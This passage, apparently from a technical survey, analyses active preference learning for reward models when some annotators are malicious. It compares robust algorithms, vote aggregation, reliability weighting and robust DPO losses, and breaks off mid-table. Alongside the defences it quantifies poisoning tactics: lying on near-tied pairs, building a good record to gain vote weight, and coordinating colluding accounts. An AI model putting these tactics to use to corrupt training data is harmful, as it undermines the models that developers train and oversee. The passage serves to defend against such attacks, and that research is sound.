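| Adaptive corruption | An adversary who sees each query before deciding whether to lie | A total budget C |

*Robust Interactive Learning* (Balcan and Hanneke, 2011) notes that bounded noise changes the number of labels active learning needs only by constant and logarithmic factors, but the constant can be large. *Revisiting Perceptron* (Yan and Zhang, 2017) proves that any active learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/(1−2η)², where η < 50 per cent is the maximum probability that a label is wrong. This factor is 1.6 at η = 10 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent. A Bradley-Terry pool in which every true margin is at least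 1 has η = 27 per cent and a factor of 4.7. If margins go down to 0.1, the factor is about 400. A pool that contains ties doesn't meet the bounded noise condition, because a label on a tied pair is wrong half the time.

Tsybakov noise allows for ties. In *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise*, Li and Zhang (2024) define it as noise where the share of examples with a flip probability within t of one half is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), for constants A and α. Under Bradley-Terry, a pair with a true margin m near zero has a flip probability of about 1/2 − |m|/4, which is within t of one half when |m| is below 4t. If margins are spread evenly near zero, the share of such pairs is proportional to t, so α = 1/2.

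At that value, the best possible number of labels grows as 1/ε, where ε is the target excess error. Li and Zhang's algorithm runs in a reasonable time, but its guaranteed number of labels grows as 1/ε^10. For a target of 0.1, the two factors are 10 and 10 billion. Efficient active learners usually concentrate on a small region near the boundary, and their proofs require a classifier with a small error rate there. In preference learning, the options in that region are nearly tied, and even the true preferences predict answers little better than chance. These theorems also don't use the exact Bradley-Terry formula. Logistic regression does, which is one reason Zhao and Jun could prove far better results for honest annotators.

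Without assumptions about where the false labels lie, active learning can guarantee only a limited reduction in the number of labels needed. Balcan and Hanneke build on a lower bound by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, under which any active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels in the worst case. Here η is the error rate of the best classifier, ε is the error allowed above η, and d measures the complexity of the class. Learning from random examples takes about dη/ε² labels, so active learning reduces the number by at most a factor of about 1/η. In the hard case, most draws are of one easy example, and the rest are of d−1 others whose labels are nearly evenly split. For η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, these others make up 24 per cent of the draws, and each splits 58–42 in an unknown direction. Finding the direction takes on the order of 144 answers for each one.

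Malicious annotators add to this noise. If 5 per cent of annotators reverse their honest opinion, the factor 1−2η shrinks by a tenth on every pair, and the number of labels in Yan and Zhang's bound rises by 23 per cent. If instead 5 per cent of answers come from annotators who always choose the worse response, most answers will be wrong on any pair with a true margin below about 0.105. The majority answer then no longer matches the true preference on every pair, so the bounded and Tsybakov noise conditions both fail. The affected pairs are those where a wrong ordering loses the least reward.

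### Searching with a limited number of lies

The Rényi-Ulam game is the simplest model of an adaptive liar. One player thinks of a number, and the other finds it by asking yes-or-no questions. Up to C of the answers may be lies. Placing a response in a ranked list, the earlier example of binary search, is the same game if honest annotators never err.

A counting argument gives the minimum number of questions. If at most one of q answers is a lie, each place in the list could produce 1 + q different sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each position where the lie could fall. No two places can share a sequence, and only 2^q sequences exist. For 1,024 places, the minimum is 14 questions, the smallest q for which 1,024 × (1 + q) is at most 2^q.

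| Lies allowed | Minimum number of questions for 1,024 places |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 10 | 41 |

Rivest, Meyer, Kleitman and colleagues proved in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures* (1980) that comparisons alone can nearly reach this minimum. When up to C answers are false, their strategy finds one of N places with log₂N + C log₂log₂N questions, plus a term of order C log C. Each lie therefore adds a few questions, whereas in a plain binary search one lie can eliminate the half of the list that contains the target.

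If at most C answers are false, a learner that counts how many answers contradict each possible position of the target, and rules a position out only after C + 1 contradictions, will never rule out the correct one. This holds even if an attacker sees every question and chooses the most damaging moment to lie. But C has to cover honest mistakes too. If honest annotators choose the worse response in 10 per cent of comparisons, a search of 40 questions will contain about four false answers even without an attacker.

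### Eliminating hypotheses under corruption

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, study a similar problem for classifiers when honest labels are also noisy. The learner receives a stream of n unlabelled examples and decides whether to request a label for each. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, which in preference learning would be candidate values of θ. R* is the error rate of the best hypothesis, counting honest inconsistency as error. The excess error of any other hypothesis is its error rate minus R*.

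The adversary is oblivious, meaning that it chooses how far to shift the probability of each label at each step before the stream starts. The corruption at step t is the largest shift on any possible example, and C is the sum of these corruptions over all n steps, including steps when the learner does not request a label.

Chen and colleagues first analyse passive learning, which labels every example and picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors. When C is at most n/8, its excess error is about ε + R*C/n. The factor R* appears because false labels can change the comparison between two hypotheses only on examples where their predictions differ. Two nearly perfect hypotheses rarely differ, so most false labels affect their error counts equally.

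The active learner, RobustCAL, asks for a label only if at least two surviving hypotheses disagree about the example. At checkpoints it discards every hypothesis whose error rate exceeds the best survivor's by more than a threshold, which allows for chance and shrinks as t grows. As the list of hypotheses gets shorter, the survivors disagree less often and the learner asks for fewer labels.

Chen and colleagues give a counter-example in which this fails. Put in terms of preferences, with round numbers that fit their construction, 64 per cent of pairs are exact ties, 1 per cent are clear pairs of a rare kind, and 35 per cent are clear pairs of a common kind. Hypothesis 1 predicts A for every pair, which is correct for all the clear pairs. Hypothesis 2 predicts B for the ties and the rare clear pairs.

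| Answers on tied pairs | Error of hypothesis 1 | Error of hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50% for A | 32% | 33% |
| Corrupted, 46.9% for A | 34% | 31% |

Once the learner has enough corrupted answers, it discards hypothesis 1. It then has no competing hypotheses to choose between, so it never asks another question, even if the attack stops. A passive learner would recover once the corrupted stretch made up less than a quarter of the stream.

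Only one annotator in sixteen would need to always choose B on tied pairs to cause exactly this shift. By the earlier formula for the evidence of a lean, detecting the shift at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 1,500 answers on tied pairs. Malicious labels on ties thus do lasting harm to this learner, even though honest annotators split evenly on those pairs.

The repair raises the threshold by half the share of examples on which the two hypotheses disagree. Here they disagree on 65 per cent of pairs, so the threshold rises by 32.5 points, far more than the 3-point gap that eliminated hypothesis 1. Corruption is limited to an average of 1/8 per step, so it can change the gap between the hypotheses' error rates by at most a quarter of the share on which they disagree. The rest of the increase allows for errors in estimating that share.

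With this change, RobustCAL uses about R*n + log n labels to match the accuracy of passive learning. But this guarantee holds only if the total corruption stays below t/8 at every checkpoint t. An adversary who falsifies all the early labels and then stops breaks this condition, even if those labels are a small share of the whole stream. The guarantee therefore does not cover the early attacks that could do most to redirect later queries.

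### Soft elimination

Chen and colleagues' new algorithm, CALruption, keeps every hypothesis throughout. It divides the stream into epochs, each four times as long as the one before. After each epoch, it estimates how much worse each hypothesis is than the best one, and it uses these estimates to set the probability of requesting each example's label in the next epoch. The probability is high when good hypotheses disagree about the example, and low but above zero when only poor ones do.

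The learner has to correct for asking about some examples more often than others. It divides each observed error by the probability of making that query, so a label that it had a 10 per cent chance of requesting counts ten times. This makes the average correct but occasionally produces very large values, so the learner uses an estimator of the mean that limits the effect of extreme values.

CALruption can recover because it keeps testing hypotheses that have performed badly. It bases each epoch's estimate mainly on that epoch's labels and gives the previous estimate a small weight. Past corruption distorts the estimated gaps by at most an amount proportional to C divided by the length of the current epoch. If the adversary stops, this bound falls by a factor of four with every epoch.

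The next table compares the three methods for R* = 0.1 and a target ε of 0.01. It leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples in the stream | Labels | Excess error | Limit on corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | 1,100 | 1,100 | ε + R*C/n | C at most n/8 |
| RobustCAL with the larger threshold | 1,100 | about 117 | ε + R*C/n | At most t/8 at every checkpoint |
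| CALruption | 10,000 | about 109 + C | ε + C/n | None |

CALruption needs about (R*)²n + log n + C labels. It reads more of the stream than RobustCAL to reach the same accuracy because its estimates have to be more cautious. Chen and colleagues leave open whether it must. When the corruption in every epoch is below 1/32 of the epoch's length, the error term falls to R*C/n and the number of extra labels falls to about R*C.

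Even with only two hypotheses, a target of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires more than 500 million unlabelled examples. The proof also multiplies the excess error from C/n by 24. If 5 per cent of annotators reverse every answer according to a fixed rule, C/n can be as high as 0.05, which puts the bound on excess error above 1, so it guarantees nothing. RobustCAL with the larger threshold does better in this case, because a steady 5 per cent is below its limit of 12.5 per cent. Its corresponding term is 4R*C/n, or 0.06 if the best hypothesis errs on 30 per cent of answers.

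Both algorithms also have to compare all the hypotheses with each other, which isn't feasible for a reward model with thousands of weights. The number of labels they need depends on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly the region of disagreement grows with distance from the best hypothesis. Chen and colleagues treat this coefficient as a constant, but it can be large.

### Narrowing the queries to a band

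*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives polynomial-time algorithms for examples drawn from an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such distributions include the standard bell curve in many dimensions and have no gaps, so this assumption rules out pools like the earlier one with two kinds of pair, in which uncertainty sampling got stuck.

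The method resembles uncertainty sampling. In each round, the learner asks only about examples in a band around its current boundary, then fits a new separator close to the old one. Outside the band, the remaining candidate separators almost always agree, so the learner needs only a moderate error rate inside the band to cut the overall error by a constant factor. This takes about the same number of labels each round. The band narrows geometrically, so reaching an error of ε takes about log(1/ε) rounds.

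An adversary can concentrate false labels in the band. If 0.1 per cent of all pairs have false answers and the band contains 1 per cent of the pairs, putting every false answer in the band makes 10 per cent of the acquired labels false. This is the exposure effect. The proof allows for it by requiring η to be below a constant times ε, which keeps the share of false labels tolerable even in the last and narrowest band.

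The theorem nevertheless limits how much this exposure can amplify the damage. No learner can tolerate a malicious noise rate above ε/(1+ε), and Awasthi and colleagues' active learner tolerates a rate within a constant factor of this limit. In the example, the share of false labels rises a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 per cent, but the error cannot rise as much, because even misordering every pair in the band would affect only 1 per cent of the pool.

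Under malicious noise, an adversary can also plant an example that lies close to the boundary but has a very large feature vector, and its loss can outweigh the losses of many honest examples. Before asking for labels, the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted examples do not vary too much in any direction close to the current separator. The weighting uses no labels, so it works even if annotators label the planted examples falsely. However, the feature differences of real response pairs may not have a log-concave distribution, and developers would find it hard to check this in thousands of dimensions.

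Yan and Zhang's active perceptron uses a simpler update. The weight vector w has length 1, and so does every example x, which comes from a uniform distribution over all directions. When an answer contradicts the current prediction, the algorithm replaces w with

w − 2(w·x)x.

The learner queries examples with margins between b/2 and b, where b shrinks as learning proceeds. It skips the examples closest to the decision boundary because updating on them would hardly change its weight vector w.

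The same formula gives the effect of a false label. A flip either causes an update that should not happen or prevents one that should, and either way the next w is off by 2|w·x|. A false answer at margin b therefore causes twice the error of one at b/2, and one on an exact tie would have no effect. In logistic regression, the gradient shift did not depend on the margin, so the harm from a flip on a close pair depends on the learning algorithm as well as the selection rule. Early flips also cause larger errors in the perceptron than late ones, because b is larger early on.

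For adversarial label noise, the perceptron tolerates a rate of about ε/(log d + log log(1/ε)), somewhat less than the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, and needs about d log(1/ε) labels. With 4,096 features and a target error of 0.01, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 19,000 labels, compared with 410,000 for passive learning. But the perceptron then tolerates noise in only about 0.1 per cent of all pairs, and honest disagreement alone would exceed that rate many times over.

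### Guarantees against an adaptive annotator

In the threat model, a malicious annotator sees the pair the learner chose before deciding whether to lie, while honest annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Guarantee | Can the attacker react to the learner? | Can honest annotators split evenly on some pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi-Ulam search | Yes | No |
| RobustCAL with the larger threshold | No | Yes |
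| CALruption | No | Yes |
| Awasthi and colleagues, malicious noise | Partly, since the planted pairs can depend on the learner's state but their labels cannot change after that | Only if wrong answers total less than a constant times ε |
| Active perceptron, bounded noise | No | No |

When the learner labels only a small part of the pool, an adaptive adversary can make a much larger share of the labels false than an oblivious one with the same number of corruptions. If the learner queries 100 of 10,000 pairs, an adaptive annotator with 20 flips can use them all on queried pairs and make 20 per cent of the labels false. An oblivious adversary doesn't know which pairs the learner will query, so it would have to corrupt about 2,000 steps to reach the same share. A bound on C that looks harmless in CALruption's theorem could therefore still allow a serious attack by an annotator. Chen and colleagues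 suggest adaptive adversaries as a topic for future work.

Random assignment can partly close this gap. If the platform gives each queried pair to a malicious annotator with probability 5 per cent, a queried label is false with probability at most 5 per cent, whatever the annotators know about the learner. If honest answers are consistent, this is a form of bounded noise. Yan and Zhang's proof tracks the expected progress of each step given the previous ones, so it should also hold when annotators change tactics, although Yan and Zhang do not claim this. The argument fails if annotators can pick their own tasks, or if honest answers are close to evenly split.

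The contextual dueling bandit setting from the first section fits the threat model most closely. It assumes linear scores, noisy honest comparisons and an adaptive adversary. Its guarantee concerns regret, the reward lost while learning, with an extra loss proportional to C, but it does not show how many labels active selection would save under attack. No published theorem appears to cover both an adaptive attacker and Bradley-Terry noise with ties while guaranteeing that active selection needs fewer labels than random selection.

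## Asking several annotators about the same comparison

Developers can protect a model by collecting several labels for the same pair, so that honest annotators outvote a malicious one. Each extra label offsets some of the savings from active selection, so it makes sense to repeat only the queries whose labels influence the model most. Repetition works well when one option in the pair is clearly better, but it can strengthen an attack when the two are close.

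### What it costs to repeat every query

Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu (2015), in *S²*, give the standard bound. Their algorithm looks for the boundary between two classes of items in a network by repeatedly querying the midpoint between two items with opposite labels. Like binary search, it trusts every answer. They show that any algorithm of this kind can tolerate errors if it repeats each query and takes the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability g, the number of labels per query is

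log(n/ε) / (2(0.5 − g)²),

rounded up, where n is the number of items and ε is the added chance of failure. The formula follows from a Chernoff bound, which says that most of k independent answers are wrong with probability at most e^(−2k(0.5−g)²). Setting this equal to ε/n keeps the total risk over n items below ε.

The next table applies the bound to the earlier binary search, which used ten comparisons to place a response among 1,023 others. The allowed chance of failure is 5 per cent.

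| Error rate g | Factor before the logarithm | Answers per comparison | Answers for the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 32 | 320 |
| 30% | 12.5 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 45% | 200 | 1,986 | 19,860 |
| 50% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Repeating every query is wasteful even when 10 per cent of answers are wrong. A learner that keeps a probability for each position in the list, as in the earlier example, needs only about 19 answers on average.

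The bound also assumes that errors are independent, which they are not when the same annotator answers twice or when two annotators work together.

### Majority votes and soft labels

Suppose 10 per cent of the annotators are malicious, and the platform draws annotators at random. The malicious annotators always vote for A on tied pairs, and for the unpopular response on pairs that honest annotators split 95 to 5. The developers can record either the majority response or a soft label, which is the share of votes that each response received.

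| Votes per pair | Tied pair: majority for A | Tied pair: average soft label for A | 95–5 pair: majority for the unpopular answer | 95–5 pair: average soft label for the unpopular answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 55.0% | 5.7% | 14.5% |
| 9 | 62.1% | 55.0% | 0.5% | 14.5% |

On the clear pair, majority voting nearly eliminates the effect of the attack. On the tied pair it increases the bias, and with 99 votes A would win about 84 per cent of the time. Majority voting also increases the bias on any other pair where the malicious votes outweigh the honest preference. With 10 per cent of annotators malicious, this includes every pair that honest annotators split more evenly than about 56 to 44, which corresponds to a true margin below about 0.22.

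A soft label s, the share of votes for A, enters the logistic preference loss as

−s log sigmoid(m) − (1−s) log sigmoid(−m).

The gradient for a comparison is (p−s)x, where s is the label. If s is a soft label, the average of three votes, flipping one vote shifts the gradient by a third of x. If s is the majority vote, flipping one vote shifts the gradient by all of x when the other two votes disagree, and otherwise has no effect. The other two disagree half the time on a tied pair but only 9.5 per cent of the time on a pair that annotators split 95–5. On average, a flipped vote therefore does less damage with soft labels on tied pairs and with majority labels on clear pairs.

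Developers cannot easily choose between them pair by pair, because three honest votes on a perfect tie are unanimous a quarter of the time.

Majority voting also changes what the model learns. Training on nine-vote majorities for the 95–5 pair would give a fitted margin of about 5.3, although honest annotators' answers imply 2.9. Soft labels give 1.8, which is too low because they keep the malicious votes.

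Hard labels are more common than soft labels, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), although soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. Soft labels preserve malicious disagreement equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref by counting a tie as half a vote for each response, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie give A 62.5 per cent of the vote.

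*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found a similar trade-off when training models to detect sexism in Arabic comments. Its results were consistent with soft labels moving predictions towards the middle of the scale, which brings them closer to the annotators' labels when annotators disagree and further away when they agree.

### Giving the hardest items to the best annotators

Developers can also keep to one label per item and choose more carefully who provides it. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) propose OLAS, a method that chooses the items and the labellers together. It assumes that labellers make more mistakes on items the model is uncertain about. Under this assumption, sending the most uncertain items to the most accurate labellers minimises the highest predicted error rate. OLAS also skips an item if even the best available labeller's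 predicted error rate is above a set limit.

Ahadi and colleagues tested OLAS on five classification datasets with simulated labellers, whose accuracy ranged from 50 to 95 per cent. Each run had ten rounds of queries. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Uncertain items are those with the highest entropy.

| Dataset | Random items, random labellers | Uncertain items, random labellers | Uncertain items, best labellers | Uncertain items, majority vote | OLAS |
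|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.358 | 0.309 | 0.778 |
| Radar signals | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.916 |
| Sonar signals | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.711 | 0.800 |
| Spam emails | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.949 |
| Forest cover | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.408 | 0.438 | 0.452 |

With random labellers, uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection on four of the five datasets, by 0.8 to 4.0 points. Ahadi and colleagues write that it did worse on all five, but their figures show that it did better on the radar data. Sending uncertain items to the best labellers recovered all of the loss on the sonar and forest data, less than half on spam and none on heart disease.

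Most of OLAS's lead must therefore come from skipping items, and the simulation favoured skipping. A simulated label was wrong whenever its noise score was 0.2 or higher, and OLAS rejected any label with a score above 0.2, so almost every label it accepted was correct. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules are not independent.

The simulated labellers resemble attackers more than careless workers. On a two-class dataset, a labeller with 50 per cent accuracy always gave the wrong answer when the model's predicted probability was between about 14 and 86 per cent, and the right answer otherwise. Someone who lies on close pairs and answers clear ones honestly would produce the same pattern, although OLAS was given the simulated labellers' accuracy in advance.

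In the majority-vote runs, all the labellers voted on each item, so the method labelled far fewer items: 16 emails per round instead of 258 on the spam data. Majority voting still did better than single labels from random labellers on three datasets. But under a second, harsher noise rule, it scored 0.087 on spam, compared with 0.143 for single labels. When most labellers get an item wrong, a vote makes the wrong answer almost certain.

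A test with real workers gave a different result. It used 700 music clips that 44 people had sorted into genres with an average accuracy of 73 per cent. Uncertainty sampling with random labellers scored 0.671, better than random selection at 0.650. Choosing the best labellers raised the score to 0.690, slightly above OLAS at 0.682. Majority voting scored only 0.577. Most worker–clip combinations had no recorded answer, so a fitted noise model supplied the missing ones.

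These results support matching annotators to items when mistakes are honest, but the same policy could help an attacker who first builds a good record. Suppose one of 20 annotators is malicious, and the five with the best records label the closest quarter of the pairs. If the malicious annotator joins the five by answering clear pairs honestly, that annotator supplies 20 per cent of the labels on the closest pairs instead of 5 per cent. If each pair gets only one label, no other answer can correct a malicious one. Ahadi and colleagues note the same risk for ordinary mistakes.

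### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If several people label the same items, developers can estimate how much to trust each person. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for doing this. The best known, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, assumes that each item has a true answer and that annotators make mistakes independently and at fixed rates. It estimates the true answers from the votes, re-estimates each annotator's reliability from those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

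Compared with majority voting, this lowered the error rate of the combined labels on three crowd-labelled datasets from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent, 21.3 to 12.0 per cent and 10.3 to 7.3 per cent.

When a comparison has two possible answers and mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the best weight for an annotator's vote is log(w/(1−w)), where w is the probability that the annotator is right. The weight is 1.4 when w is 80 per cent, zero at 50 per cent and −1.4 at 20 per cent. An annotator who reverses every answer therefore provides as much information as they would by answering honestly.

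Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, test labellers on a few items that experts have labelled, then reverse the votes of those who are mostly wrong. In their model, a malicious labeller works out the correct answer and consistently flips it. They also show that the accuracy of five existing ways of combining votes fell steeply once the share of bad labellers grew too large.

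An annotator who lies only on close pairs defeats this approach and can also pass golden questions. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each annotator reports the true preference with a fixed probability w. Answers on tied pairs give no information about w, so the estimate of w comes from the other pairs, but the model applies it to close pairs too.

Weighting votes by estimated reliability can even give a careful attacker more influence. Suppose honest annotators are right on 80 per cent of the pairs used to estimate reliability, and the attacker is right on 95 per cent. The attacker's vote has a weight of 2.94, and two honest votes have a combined weight of 2.77, so the attacker can outvote two honest annotators on a close pair, which would be impossible under simple majority voting. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*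 (2021) studies attacks on systems that weight workers by estimated reliability.

Some newer models allow an annotator's reliability to vary from item to item. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that gives each annotator a usual pattern of errors and treats occasional departures from it as outliers, which is close to how this attacker behaves. On three image datasets, its accuracy was 92.1, 87.6 and 93.7 per cent, compared with 90.1, 87.2 and 81.1 per cent for the best of the other methods. But images have a correct class, which tied pairs lack, and the annotators were not trying to mislead anyone.

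### Collusion and random assignment

Voting is less useful if one person controls several of the votes. Suppose 100 accounts each label 30 pairs, so that each of 1,000 pairs gets three votes. One person controls ten of the accounts. If annotators can choose their own tasks, this person can put two votes on each of 150 pairs and decide all of them. If the platform instead assigns three accounts at random to each pair, the person controls a majority on only about 26 pairs.

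Random assignment also prevents the attacker from choosing which 26 pairs these are. However, all ten accounts can still follow a simple rule, such as favouring longer responses, on any pair they are given. On ties, they then have the effect shown in the table of majority votes, without needing to label the same pairs.

On close pairs, collusion is easier to detect than a single annotator's bias. Two independent annotators agree on about half of tied pairs, while two accounts that follow the same rule always agree. Developers would need about 17 tied pairs labelled by both accounts to identify two such accounts among 100 with odds of 20 to 1. Under random assignment, two accounts share an average of 0.6 pairs. Giving every account the same 17 pairs would provide enough overlap, but it would take 1,700 answers, more than half the number in the original project.

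Clustering methods can combine weaker evidence from many accounts. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one that groups annotators by how strongly their answers correlate, combines the votes within each group, and then combines the groups' results. Ten accounts held by one person would then count roughly as one. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, this method beat methods that ignored the groups. For preferences, it would also reduce the influence of honest people who share a taste.

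Random assignment conflicts with sending the closest pairs to the best annotators. Developers could compromise by drawing at random from a large group of qualified annotators. If 15 rather than five of the 20 annotators in the earlier example qualified, the malicious one would supply about 7 per cent of the labels on the closest pairs.

### When a second label is worth more than a new pair

Suppose one label decides how the model orders a certain share of all pairs, as the label on the odd prompt did in the pool constructed by Das and colleagues. Let f be the probability that the label is false, whether by mistake or on purpose. The developers ask a second annotator about the same pair, and a third only if the first two disagree. The probability of a wrong majority is then 3f² − 2f³, so repetition lowers the error rate on the affected pairs by

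f(1−f)(1−2f).

This takes 1 + d extra labels on average, where d = 2f(1−f) is the probability that two annotators disagree.

The developers could instead use a label on a new pair in a direction that no label covers yet. Without that label, the model orders the pairs in that direction by chance, so one label lowers their error rate from 50 per cent to f. If both directions affect equally many pairs, the new pair reduces the overall error rate 1 + 1/d times as much per label as the repeat.

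| Probability that an answer is false | Probability that two annotators disagree | Value of a new pair, relative to a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 26 times |
| 5% | 9.5% | 12 times |
| 14.5% | 25% | 5 times |
| 30% | 42% | 3.4 times |

When a comparison is close to a tie, the ratio falls towards 3, but neither kind of label helps the model much. If malicious votes push f above 50 per cent, both kinds make the model worse on average.

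The calculation does not apply in directions that many labels already cover, because no single label determines the ordering there. Labeling a new pair with a similar feature difference reduces the effect of a false label as much as repeating the original comparison would, and it also adds information about another pair.

A second label on the same pair is therefore worth more than a label on a new pair only if the existing label decides the order of more than 1 + 1/d times as many pairs as the new one would, where d is the probability that two annotators disagree. Developers can estimate d by having two annotators label a small random sample of pairs, which is safer than relying on the model's margins. If annotators disagree a quarter of the time, the threshold is 5. A label that decides the order of 2 per cent of all pairs is then worth checking with a second annotator if the best new query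 would decide 0.3 per cent, but not if it would decide 0.5 per cent.

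## Losses and weights that limit one label's influence

Repeating comparisons requires extra labels. Developers can instead keep one label per pair and change how much each label affects training, through the loss or by weighting each pair. Whether this weakens an attack depends on which labels lose influence, and these may be the labels on pairs that the selection rule chose as informative.

### How far a flip shifts the gradient under each loss

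Under the plain logistic loss, flipping a label shifts the gradient by x, whatever the margin. Under DPO the shift is βx, and the formulas below use β = 1.

Conservative DPO, a form of label smoothing that practitioners were already using in 2023, treats every label as slightly doubtful. Let ℓ(m) = −log sigmoid(m) be the loss for an answer in favour of A, and let e be the share of labels that the developers assume to be wrong. The loss for an answer A becomes

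(1−e) ℓ(m) + e ℓ(−m),

and for an answer B the two terms swap places. The gradients are

- answer A: −(1−e)(1−p)x + epx = (p − (1−e))x
- answer B: (1−e)px − e(1−p)x = (p − e)x

Flipping one label changes the gradient by (1−2e)x, which is 0.8x at e = 0.1. Training with this value of e gives the same result as training on soft labels of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased. Suppose honest annotators would all choose A and chance reverses 10 per cent of their answers. The average soft label is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although the honest answer is 1. Their own loss, rDPO, subtracts the second term where conservative DPO adds it:

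[(1−e) ℓ(m) − e ℓ(−m)] / (1−2e).

The gradients are now

- answer A: (p − (1−e)/(1−2e))x
- answer B: (p + e/(1−2e))x

and a flip shifts the gradient by x/(1−2e). At e = 0.1 an answer A counts as a label of 1.125 and an answer B as −0.125. With 10 per cent random flips the average is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, so the exaggeration exactly offsets the false labels on average. The cost is that each individual flip has 1.25 times its usual effect at e = 0.1, 2.5 times at e = 0.3 and 5 times at e = 0.4.

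The next table shows the effect on a fitted model for 100 labels on the same feature difference, x = 1, with e = 0.1 and no regularisation.

| Loss | Shift from one flip | Margin with 80 answers for A | Margin with 79 answers for A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | x | 1.39 | 1.32 | −0.061 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.8x | 1.05 | 1.00 | −0.041 |
| rDPO | 1.25x | 1.95 | 1.84 | −0.110 |

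The margins change by more unequal amounts than the gradient does, because each loss also changes p(1−p) at the fitted margin and therefore H.

However, an attacker needs the same number of flips to reverse the model's preference under all three losses. Each gives a margin of zero when 50 of the 100 answers favour A, so if 80 originally favour A, 30 flips produce a tie and 31 reverse the order. With many different pairs and small margins, conservative DPO multiplies all the fitted margins by about 1−2e, and rDPO divides them by the same factor. Conservative DPO therefore makes the model less confident but does little to protect its choices.

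Chowdhury and colleagues prove that when labels are flipped at random at a known rate e, rDPO's estimation error in a log-linear policy is of order √(d/n) / (1−2e), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. At e = 0.1, developers need about 1.6 times as many labels to reach the same error as with clean data. Developers rarely know e, so the paper suggests tuning it by cross-validation. The proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped, which would not hold if an attacker chose which pairs to flip.

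### Discounting labels that contradict the model

DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict a confident model. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reduce that weight. If q is the probability that the model gives to the answer the annotator did not choose, DPO weights the label's gradient by q, and ROPO weights it by

4α/(1+α)² × q × (1 + α(1−q)).

The constant α controls how strongly the loss discounts contradictions, and the first factor scales the weight so that its largest possible value is 1. The formula follows from adding α × q to the DPO loss, since the derivative of q with respect to the margin has size q(1−q).

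The next table evaluates the weight at α = 14, the value in the paper's main experiments.

| Margin in favour of A | Weight of an honest answer A | Weight of a false answer B | Shift from a flip under ROPO | Shift under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.99x | x |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.98x | x |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.37x | x |
| Very large | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25x | x |

Multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so only the differences between rows matter. For the same x, flipping the label of a tied pair shifts ROPO's gradient 5.4 times as far as flipping the label of a pair with a margin of 4. The common intuition about close pairs therefore holds for ROPO, at least for the gradient.

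Uncertainty sampling collects labels at margins near zero, where ROPO gives both false and honest labels 99.6 per cent of the maximum weight. ROPO would mainly reduce the weight of labels on clear pairs, which uncertainty sampling seldom requests.

The added term also makes predictions more one-sided than the labels. Liang and colleagues prove that the best model trained on that term alone predicts the majority answer with certainty, provided random flips affect fewer than half the labels. On close pairs this has the same drawback as majority voting. Suppose one annotator in ten always chooses A on tied pairs and the rest split evenly, so 55 per cent of labels favour A. The DPO loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 55 per cent, while the full ROPO loss at α = 14 is lowest at 79 per cent.

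It also weakens the honest corrections that Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule is meant to find. Under DPO, an honest answer that contradicts a margin of 4 has about twice the weight of an answer on a tied pair, but under ROPO it has less than a third of the weight of an answer on a tied pair.

Each round of ROPO also removes the 20 per cent of training examples with the highest loss and generates new responses to their prompts. This filter also works less well on close pairs. The paper shows that when 30 per cent of labels are flipped at random and honest annotators split 60–40 on a pair, the DPO loss reliably separates true labels from false ones only if the model's predictions are within 4 percentage points of their final values. This margin shrinks to zero as pairs approach a tie. For Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, 60 per cent of the fifth of examples with the highest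 ROPO loss had false labels, compared with about 34 per cent of the fifth with the highest DPO loss.

The 2024 experiments reversed 0, 20 or 40 per cent of labels at random. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, which is small and old by current standards. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, counting each tie as half a win.

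| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
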